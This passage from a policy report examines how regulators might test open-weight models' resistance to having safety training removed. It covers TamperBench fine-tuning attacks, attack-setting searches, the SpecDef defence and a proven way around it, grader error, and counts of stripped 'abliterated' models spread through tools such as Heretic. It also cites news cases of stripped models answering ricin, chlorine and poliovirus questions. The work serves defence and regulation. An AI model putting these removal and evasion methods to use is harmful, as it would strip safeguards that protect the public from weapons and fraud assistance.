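| Multilingual | Translates the harmful examples into French | 0.76 |
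| Style modulation | Adds a bland description of the setting to each harmful example | 0.76 |
| Harmless, all weights | Fine-tunes every weight on passages from books | — |
| Harmless, LoRA | Does the same with LoRA | — |
| Embedding | Leaves the weights alone and tunes extra numerical input that accompanies the request | — |

A small change in an attack's settings can decide the result. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to a model defended with TAR. At the lowest learning rate, the model still scored only 31 percent on the WMDP biology exam after 510 steps, so a laboratory that tried only that rate would have passed it. At a rate five times higher, the model reached 61 percent in about 126 steps.

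TamperBench therefore searches for good attack settings. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, a program called Optuna runs 40 trials. In each trial, it picks a learning rate, a training length between 16 and 1,024 steps, a format for the examples and a few other settings, then fine-tunes a copy of the model and scores it. It uses the scores so far to choose the next settings. Afterwards, the tester discards every copy that lost more than 10 percent of its MMLU-Pro score and records the most harmful of the rest. Because the search optimizes only for harmfulness and the tester applies the MMLU-Pro limit at the end, some of the 40 trials may go to settings that wreck the model. TamperBench does not search for settings for the embedding attack, because one run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

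Hossain and colleagues rank the models by their worst score on any attack and by their average score on the malicious attacks. The worst score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence, it ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90, so their order means little. Models with the full course of later training held up slightly better than the base models in the Qwen3 family, but slightly worse in the Llama family.

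The ranking also partly measures ability. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the largest 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12 and 10 percent). The small model looked safer mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but before any attack it scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 45 percent. Part of that gap came from formatting, since the TAR model failed to give the letter of its answer in 22 percent of responses, and a more flexible grader raised its score to 24 percent.

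Larger models did no better in a smaller experiment. After 30 trials of harmful LoRA fine-tuning on 64 examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

A regulator that adopted TamperBench would get a fixed list of attacks, a range of settings, a number of trials, a grader and a usefulness test. It would still have to choose the pass mark and estimate what the attacks cost. If the rule protects only refusals about biological weapons, the regulator would also have to replace the test requests, which cover harm in general. The software includes WMDP and other tests of dangerous subjects for this purpose, as well as a test for needless refusals.

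The nine attacks also leave out weight editing, so a model could pass and still have its refusals removed by a method that needs no training. The training set is fixed at 1,350 examples. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The software lets testers add attacks and change these limits, but the rule would have to specify who decides when to do so.

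### A ceiling on the cost of removal, but no floor

Someone who holds the weights can always train further, so a developer can make removal more expensive but not impossible. The expense matters only up to the price of the attacker's best alternative:

effective resistance = the lowest of (cost of stripping this model, cost of getting equal help from another model, cost of training a new one).

Suppose a defence raises the cost of removing one model's safety training from $3 to $5,000, but anyone can still do the same to an equally capable model for $3. The defended model may pass a $1,000 test, but an attacker can simply use the other model. The same defence would do more good on the most capable open-weight model, at least until a competitor released an equally capable one.

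A test can establish only an upper limit on the cost of removing safety training. If an attack works for $40, removal costs at most $40. But even if a hundred attacks fail at $1,000 each, another might still work for $40.

A mathematical proof could in principle supply the missing floor. Rosati and colleagues looked for one. They treat a defence as a single change to the weights, made before release, that should maximise the number of training steps an attacker needs. Their attacker can change the weights freely but can't afford to train a model from scratch or to distil this one, meaning to train another model to imitate it. They also assume that the model's error varies smoothly with its weights. For ordinary gradient descent, the standard method of training, the number of steps *k* that is enough to bring the gradient down to a small value *ε* is then

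*k* ≥ (*L* × *d*)² / *ε*².

Here *d* is the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants, and *L* is a limit on how sharply the error can curve. Where the curve is sharp, large steps overshoot, so training has to take small ones. Doubling *L* quadruples this number of steps. A faster method, on an error surface shaped like a bowl, needs only

*k* ≥ √(2*Ld*² / *ε*) − 1,

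where *ε* is now the error that remains. Doubling *L* then adds only about 40 percent. Both formulas give a number of steps that guarantees success, so an attacker could still succeed sooner.

The developer can do little about *d*, because fine-tuning seldom has to move the weights of a pre-trained model far. The developer can raise *L*, though, and Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef method does this without changing the model's answers. For example, suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by 2. The developer changes the 2 to 2,000 and adds a layer that multiplies by 0.001. The output is the same, but a tiny change to the 0.001 now has an enormous effect on it. Training then has to take very small steps to stay stable, so the rest of the weights barely move. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took under 15 seconds.

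An attacker who notices the trick can multiply 2,000 by 0.001 and get the original layer back. Real models make this harder, but Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training against a broad class of defences that work by slowing it down, including their own. The attack requires a linear increase in the model's size. They conclude that a defence against determined attackers will have to work in some other way.

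They see more promise in slowing training to prevent accidents, where nobody is trying to undo the slowdown. But SpecDef slows fine-tuning on every kind of data. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as someone training it to help with a weapon, so the model might miss a second pass mark for legitimate use.

The theorem doesn't directly cover models that never learned the dangerous material, because restoring fast training doesn't supply the missing facts, but an attacker can supply them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states the more general claim in its title. A developer's evidence that it filtered its data is therefore a reason to expect a good result, but a regulator should still run the attacks.

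### How many requests and how many attacks

If a laboratory sends a modified copy 59 independent harmful requests and the copy refuses them all, the laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence that the copy complies with fewer than 5 percent of such requests, but not that it never complies. If the copy complies with a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is just under 5 percent when *p* is 5 percent and *n* is 59. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the laboratory needs 299 requests without a failure.

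Zero failures in 59 requests would satisfy the sample clause, which allows a failure rate of 5 percent, but copies that meet the limit would often fail this test. A copy with a true failure rate of 2 percent would get through 59 requests without a failure only 30 percent of the time. The laboratory can make the test fairer to developers by sending more requests and allowing a few failures. Each row of the table gives the same 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 5 percent.

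| Requests sent | Most failures allowed | Chance that a copy with a true rate of 2 percent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |

A drafter could let the laboratory start with a small test and extend it if the result is close, as the child-resistant packaging rules do. The limits would need adjusting, because each extra look at the results adds another chance to pass by luck.

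All of this assumes that the requests are independent, but harmful requests often come in families. Suppose a laboratory writes 30 requests and rewords each one nine times, for 300 in all. If the correlation between answers within a family is 0.5, the 300 requests carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. A clean result would then support the claim that the true rate is below roughly 5 percent, not 1 percent. It would also apply only to the kinds of request in the set, which is a reason for Annex A to specify how the laboratory selects the requests.

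The same arithmetic applies to the search for attacks. If one set-up in twenty would succeed, a laboratory that tries twenty at random will miss all the successful ones 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). It needs 59 trials to bring that below 5 percent. With 40 random trials, the chance of a miss is 13 percent if one set-up in twenty works, and 67 percent if only one in a hundred does. Optuna should do better than random choice because it learns from earlier trials, but no simple formula gives the improvement. If the successful attack is of a kind the laboratory never tries, more trials won't find it.

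Running more trials adds little expense when each attack is cheap. Volkov's attack on a 70-billion-weight model cost less than $2.50 in computing, so 59 such trials would cost less than $150. If each trial may use the sample clause's full $1,000, the total could reach $59,000, a small expense for a large company but a substantial one for a university group that wants to publish a model.

Testing many modified copies also creates a risk that a model will fail by chance. Suppose a laboratory makes 40 copies, each with a true fulfillment rate of 4 percent, and sends each copy 100 requests. Any one copy has about a 21 percent chance of fulfilling more than five. If the results are independent, at least one copy will almost certainly do so, and the laboratory will record a failure although every copy's true rate is within the limit. The laboratory can address this by retesting the worst copy on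 requests that were not used to choose it.

The usefulness test has the same kind of error. TamperBench used only 560 questions from MMLU-Pro to save computing. For a model that answers 45 percent correctly, the margin of error on 560 questions is about plus or minus 4 percentage points, and the 10 percent limit permits a loss of 4.5 points. A copy near the limit could count as a successful attack on one set of questions and not on another. A regulator should therefore use the full exam for any copy that would decide the outcome.

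### When the grader is wrong

People can't read every answer from dozens of modified copies, so another AI model usually does the grading. The measured failure rate then depends on the grader as well as the model. If a grader catches a share *s* of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If 3 percent of a copy's answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others will report a rate of 5.6 percent, and the copy will fail the sample clause. Missed harmful answers help the developer. If the grader catches only 80 percent of them, 299 requests without a flag support the conclusion that the true rate is below 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent.

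In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues scored the same kinds of attack with two versions of the StrongREJECT grader. The first uses a commercial model that follows a written scoring guide, and the second is a smaller model fine-tuned to give the score directly. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the first and 0.76 with the second. A rule that set a maximum score of 0.80 would have failed the model under the first grader and passed it under the second. The two graders agreed on most of the broad patterns, so either would do for research. But a legal rule has to name the grader and its exact version, and the laboratory has to keep a copy, because a provider may change or withdraw a commercial model.

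Human review can correct most of the grader's error at moderate cost. If the worst copy receives 208 requests and the grader flags 12 answers, experts can read all 12 and throw out the false alarms. They can also read a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many harmful ones the grader missed. For answers about weapons, a regulator may have trouble hiring experts who can tell a workable answer from a confident but useless one.

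### Who tests, and with what access

Defences against fine-tuning tend to perform better in their developers' tests than in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that research on these defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best methods withstand several hundred. A developer's own test is useful before release, but a regulator should not rely on it alone.

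*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out a general five-principle plan that fits a tamper test fairly well. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they work, plans how it will reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough. An open-weight developer can follow most of the plan but has little to offer on reassessment, so its evidence before release has to be stronger.

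A test score alone doesn't show how much harm a safeguard prevents. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, testers measure the effort needed to get around a model's safeguards, and the developer uses that figure to estimate how many people would give up and how much risk the remaining misuse would add. With published weights, hours of effort per attacker would be the wrong input, because one person can remove the safety training and share the resulting model with everyone else.

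In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks that reports specify the claim a test set-up was designed to support. A report on a tamper test might read: "In March, four engineers tried 59 set-ups of six kinds of attack, each costing up to $1,000. The worst copy fulfilled 3 of 208 requests about biological weapons." A court can understand that claim, and a rival expert can challenge it. The same evidence would not support the much broader claim that the model is tamper-resistant.

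Two companies began giving outside assessors deeper access in late 2026, though for other kinds of evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert in testing and independent of the company, which includes holding no equity in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access. Repeatability may matter most in court, because the other side will want to rerun the test.

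Even when an evaluator has access, the public may be able to check little of its work. METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can decide whether they trust METR, but they can't check its reasoning against the evidence.

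OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week project in unusual detail:

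- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing.
- OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may disclose whether these meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

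Transluce itself writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. It also quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

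A tamper test needs much less than this. The testers need the exact weights that the developer plans to publish, a description of any defence, and enough computing power to attack it. They don't have to interview staff or read internal messages. They should have the description, just as testers of safes get the blueprints, because attackers will have years to study a published model. A version with minimal safeguards would also help, as in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the EU code of practice.

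The test is so narrow that the laboratory can usually publish the score, the budget and the kinds of attack without revealing how the developer built its model. If it has to withhold something, the regulator and the court should still receive the complete version, much as OpenAI's safety committee does. The regulator should also assign the laboratory, or at least let the developer veto individual testers only over security or conflicts of interest. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the test without the developer's permission, so a lenient laboratory has some reason to worry about its reputation.

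### When to test again

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) complains mainly that outsiders often see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Seeing only the final version is a serious problem for risks that arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally, but it matters less for tamper resistance, because the final weights are what an attacker will download. The short notice is still a problem, because a laboratory that receives the weights three days before release can't search properly for attacks, and a developer that has already announced the date will not want to hear that the model failed.

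A rule could adapt the testing schedule in METR's draft framework. Under that schedule, the developer would run light tests during development, including each time the effective compute used in training doubles and after each later phase of training. It would run a full assessment before release and whenever the model, its settings or the assumptions behind the assessment materially change. It would also reassess its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

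For an open-weight model, the test before release has to cover every version the developer publishes, because a compressed version or one with extra training for coding may have weaker refusals than the original.

New attacks are another reason to test again. AISI lists the discovery of new ways to circumvent safeguards among the outside developments that can affect a model's capabilities in users' hands. Retesting a model that is already public can show the regulator whether last year's pass was reliable, and any attack that succeeds can be added to the list for the next release. A certificate should therefore carry a date and a version of the attack list. The rule must also specify whether a later attack that succeeds within the original budget cancels the pass or only stops the developer from relying on it for new models. Cancelling the pass without a penalty seems fair if the developer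 cooperated with the test and the attack was new.

### Public and secret tests

If a regulator publishes the whole test, developers can train their models to pass it. Hossain and colleagues showed how this might work by tuning two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Tuning one of them, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but every defended model in the comparison scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength LoRA attack. If the weak attack had been the legal test, the tuned model might have been certified with almost no evidence that it could resist a real attacker.

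Secrecy avoids some of this. According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, the UK institute planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But the institute did not intend its evaluations to declare a system "safe" or "unsafe", whereas a regulator can block a release or impose a fine. A developer that fails a secret test can't tell whether the requests fell within the rule, the attack stayed within budget or the grader made a mistake. It also can't know before release what it has to achieve, which comes close to the "guesswork" that Judge O'Connor criticised in the firearms rule.

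It would be sensible for the regulator to publish the budget, the pass mark, the permitted kinds of attack, the grader, the usefulness test and a set of practice requests, but keep the actual test requests and the exact attack settings secret. Before testing, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the request file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer could later use the hash to confirm that the regulator had not chosen harder requests after seeing the model.

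If a model failed the test, its developer would receive the requests, the answers, the grades and a full record of the attack, under an order to keep them confidential. The developer could then repeat the attack and have its own experts check the costs. The court could see the same material in a closed hearing. The regulator would then have to retire those requests and spend money writing new ones.

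Keeping the attack settings secret helps less, because the main methods are already public and an attacker can run the same kind of search as the laboratory. A developer that trains its model to withstand every published method at every setting within the budget has complied with the rule. The risk is that the published list is too short or too weak, and a regulator can reduce that risk by reserving part of each test for attacks the laboratory chooses. Those attacks would still have to stay within the published budget and the permitted kinds of change, so the developer would know the limits even if it did not know the method.

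## What happens to models after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people soon share copies without the safety training. A count that ended in March 2026 found almost 3,500 of these stripped models on the sharing site Hugging Face, along with more than 8,000 compressed copies. Most people who want a stripped model can therefore download one without having to remove the safety training themselves. It is far less clear how much harm these models do, because they run on users' own computers, where nobody else can monitor them.

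### How many there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories (pages where people post a model or dataset) for uncensored models and related datasets on Hugging Face. They consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets. The researchers searched the site for dozens of telltale terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had posted. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant. No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

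Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 1,218 known "uncensored" models and followed the links between models that uploaders record, such as which model someone fine-tuned or merged to make another. This led them to 11,598 models. They tested 84 at random and all were uncensored, so with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 4 percent of the total were wrongly identified as uncensored.

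Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had any, so 11,598 is not a count of models whose safeguards were removed. Their list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads that had no safeguards to remove.

Journalists have mostly counted modified models by their labels, which are uploaders' unverified claims. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, counts models labelled "abliterated", which means modified by weight editing. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also counts models with two other labels. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj) tested a selection of modified models, which complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs.

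| Source | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories examined in a 2025 study of models with modified safety training | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any, 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Original stripped models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies, same period | 8,164 |
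| WYSU | Abliterated models in 2024 | About 600 |
| WYSU | Abliterated models in May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

All of these numbers are small for a site that already had about two million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) surveyed it. The repositories that 10a Labs found would make up about 0.6 percent of that total.

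Uploads sped up in November 2025, after Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates weight editing. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original stripped models a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. Other causes also contributed to the increase. Heretic accounted for 54 percent of the new originals in early 2026, which suggests that people were making roughly 150 a month by other means, well above the old rate.

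### How soon they appear

None of these counts gives the usual time between a model's release and the first version with its safety training removed, and for now the only evidence is scattered cases. 10a Labs recorded when each repository was uploaded, so someone could calculate the usual time from its data.

Weidmann reported the shortest time, telling the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, writes less precisely that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models "within days of release", without listing the models. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which tests how models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

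For the largest Chinese models, the evidence gives only an upper limit on the time between a model's release and the appearance of an altered version. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found an "unrestricted" version of its successor, Kimi K3.1, on Hugging Face. Since K3.1 came out after K3, somebody made that version less than 16 weeks after K3.1's release, and perhaps much sooner. Stokel-Walker also found altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1.

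An altered model uploaded soon after the original's release may not work well. The uploader of one altered GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, but that figure comes from the uploader's own test, which doesn't show how much general ability the model kept. A regulator that wanted to use the time taken to remove safety training as evidence would need to record the date of the first altered copy that passed a usefulness test.

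### The reports of May 2026

In late May 2026, several outlets reported that people could strip open models in minutes. The original investigation was by the Financial Times, and The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reprints it. Its findings came from three different people or groups, and retellings can easily run them together:

- The newspaper itself used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin.
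- The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered models. A version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.
- Weidmann supplied the figures on Heretic's use: more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads.

The removal took ten minutes, and Llama 3.3 was well over a year old at the time. The article doesn't report how many requests the testers sent or whether an expert checked the answers. The article is good evidence that a newsroom could remove refusals quickly, but weaker evidence about what the altered models could help someone do. Google did not dispute the basic point and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

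Weidmann's figure of 3,500 is hard to reconcile with the count by 10a Labs, which implies about 1,500 new originals by all methods combined between November and early March. The larger figure may include compressed copies, or output may have jumped again in the spring.

The later coverage adds less confirmation than its volume suggests. The law firm Akerman lists the Financial Times investigation as a source for its client alert. NPR did its own reporting a few days later, but it also relied on Weidmann and on Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz. NPR added research by NCITE, a university consortium that studies terrorism and had shown abliterated models to members of Congress in April.

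### CivAI's poliovirus question

MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, and told it the aim was to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't name it or report whether anybody checked the answer.

Yoon's test of refusal was well designed because its wording gave the model every reason to refuse. In Hadley's pilot study of 27 models, the same technical requests succeeded 17 percent of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. The model's answer to Yoon is therefore strong evidence that it had stopped refusing requests on this subject.

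The demonstration doesn't show that the answer was correct, that a novice could have followed it, or that removing the safety training made it available. CivAI had earlier used a jailbreak to get a hosted Claude model to give 13 steps for recreating the same virus. According to Kiowa County Press, that model drew on a few public research papers. CivAI's co-founder, Lucas Hansen, said that recreating the virus would still take many difficult steps, laboratory equipment and rare materials, but that AI had made the core information much easier to get.

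RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is more pessimistic. Its researchers questioned three models from 2024, one of them open-weight, and judged their guidance on producing live poliovirus to be accurate. They also challenge the common view that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. If they are right, a correct written answer helps an attacker more than Hansen's caution implies. But they assessed conversations and did not test whether novices could do the work.

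The disagreement is about uplift, which Yoon's demonstration didn't measure.

### What harm is on record

The best-documented misuse is in software built on these models. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that ran on uncensored models. These services offered erotic role-play, uncensored chat, hacking help and malicious code, and the researchers report that some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse. They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime chatbots.

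On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. A classifier such as GPT-5 cannot detect how people use these applications, so the researchers judged them by their apparent purpose. They classed 411, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous ones are plainly for ordinary chat or adult fiction, and many seem to have few users. The sexual role-play and storytelling projects averaged 3.7 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

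There is less evidence of physical violence. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also reports that a cybercrime forum user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted AI to make scam calls. Neither account shows that an attack or fraud followed.

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley reports these figures without separating models stripped of their safety training from ordinary ones. This matters because ordinary models often help too. In Hadley's pilot, about a third of all responses gave real assistance with a weapon or a mass-casualty attack, though only two of the 27 models had lost their safety training. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. A fair estimate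 of the harm from stripping would count only the help the attacker could not have got from the original model.

None of these sources identifies an attack made possible by a model whose safety training had been removed. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because no provider records what people ask a downloaded model, and prosecutions come months or years after the conduct.

Download counts can't fill the gap. Weidmann's 13 million downloads would average about 3,700 per altered model, but one person can download the same model repeatedly, and automated systems download models too. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, describes Hugging Face's historical download data as prone to large variations and features that nobody can explain. Many people also download altered models for lawful reasons, some because they dislike being refused. Schwartz mentions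 cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and an NCITE researcher suggests that police could use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

### The first remover and the later user

The counts are much more useful for showing who removes safety training. In the data from 10a Labs, at least 1,055 accounts had posted original stripped models and at least 1,011 had posted compressed copies, but only 24 percent of the accounts that posted originals had also posted copies. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, and one of those accounts takes requests from the public.

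| Person | What they do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor of a method | Finds a way to remove refusals and shares the code | Research skill and time |
| First remover | Applies the method to a new model and uploads the result | Minutes and a few dollars in the cheapest cases |
| Redistributor | Compresses the result so that it runs on ordinary computers | A partly automated process |
| Later user | Downloads a copy or pays someone to run it | A download, or a small fee |

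A tamper test measures how hard it is to remove a model's safety training the first time, but most misuse would probably come from people who download the modified model later. Suppose a new defence raises the cost of removal to $10,000, and one person pays it and uploads the result. If 20,000 people then download that model, they pay nothing for the removal.

The person who first removes a model's safety training may also have quite different motives from the person who misuses the model. A fraudster might give up if removal cost more than the fraud would earn. An enthusiast who objects to AI companies deciding what people may ask could spend the same money without expecting any return. Weidmann told NPR that keeping unrestricted models from the public would "lock in power structures forever", and is working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites take abliterated models down. Companies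 sometimes pay for removal too. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned an uncensored model based on one from Mistral, and other people then posted 73 repackaged versions of it. Venice also sells access to a model called Venice Uncensored for $0.20 per million tokens of input, so its customers don't need a computer that can run the model.

The growth in applications that use stripped models suggests that how widely people use these models depends more on the effort needed to run them than on the effort needed to remove their safety training. 10a Labs found that developers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before Heretic made removal easier. The acceleration coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that lets people install and run a model with a single command. This is only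 a correlation, and AI applications of every kind were multiplying at the time, but it is consistent with the applications' instructions, 43 percent of which mention Ollama and only 14 percent of which mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

Deleting a copy of an altered model makes it only slightly harder for later users to get one. In early October, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 model marketed for cyberattacks, but the same uploader still offered another altered version a month later. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

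Size is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, enough to fill the memory of about 18 large AI chips. A person at home can download such a file but can't run it. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier that would disappear as soon as somebody offered a model of that size, with its safety training removed, as a hosted service.

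This is another reason for a legal test to use expert attackers, as the standards for safes do, instead of the "typical user" in the rule on engine settings. Passing such a test would be evidence of how long it might take for the first copy with its safety training removed to appear, but it would be almost no evidence of how hard the model is to misuse after that.

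## Setting the attacker's budget and defining ordinary effort

The budget in a tamper test should be based on the first person to remove a model's safety training, since everyone else can download the result. That person usually needs very little computing. Suitable data and the skill to use it can cost far more, although AI agents are quickly making the skill cheaper. A rule that limited only spending on computing would therefore leave out most of the effort. Chip rental prices also changed so much in 2026 that the same dollar limit would have bought noticeably different amounts of computing from month to month.

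### Units for the budget

Every unit that a rule could use has a loophole, and every one goes out of date.

| Unit | How someone could game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | A step can process one example or thousands, and a developer can tune a defence to last just past the limit | Weight editing takes no training steps |
| Harmful examples | A model can generate many training answers from one prompt | Newer attacks need almost no examples |
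| Computing | A laboratory can count only the successful run and leave out the failures | Better methods need less of it |
| Dollars | Each side can pick the price list that suits it | Rental prices rise and fall |
| Hours | A tester can rent more chips | Chips get faster |
| Skill | A laboratory can send its weakest or its strongest staff | AI agents do more of the work |
| Publicly available tools | Someone can publish or withhold a tool just before the test | One new program can change the result overnight |

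Computation is probably the hardest of these to manipulate, because a laboratory can keep its rental records, but the rule must still specify how to count it. The usual formula counts six operations per weight per token, but O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 in their pre-training, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Two laboratories could therefore run the same attack and report totals almost 40 percent apart if one used the formula and the other measured the operations.

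A fixed limit on the attacker's computing describes ordinary effort better than a share of the computing used to train the original model, because attackers' budgets don't grow with the size of the model. The European Commission uses such a share to decide who counts as a provider, but it would work badly in a tamper test. The main attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.055 percent as many tokens as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the same share would be 5.5 × 10²² operations, or roughly $114,000 of computing at late-November prices.

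A limit on hours does little to restrict an attacker unless the rule also limits the hardware. Forty training runs of nine hours each take about two weeks on one chip, or nine hours on forty chips.

### What the computing costs

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues is a useful upper case, because it was much longer than most. It used about 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

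If an H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the attack takes about 31,000 seconds, or 8.6 hours, and costs about $17 at $2 an hour. The assumed speed is fairly cautious, since O'Brien and colleagues measured 5.6 × 10¹⁴ in pre-training. Forty trial runs, the number TamperBench allows for each fine-tuning attack, cost about $690.

The $2 price is out of date. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.95 on 28 November. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

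| Price used | Per chip-hour | One run of 8.6 hours | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $17 | $690 |
| Transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $24 | $950 |
| Implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $25 | $1,020 |
| Advertised median, mid-October | $3.53 | $30 | $1,220 |
| Nebius, from 1 October | $4.50 | $39 | $1,550 |

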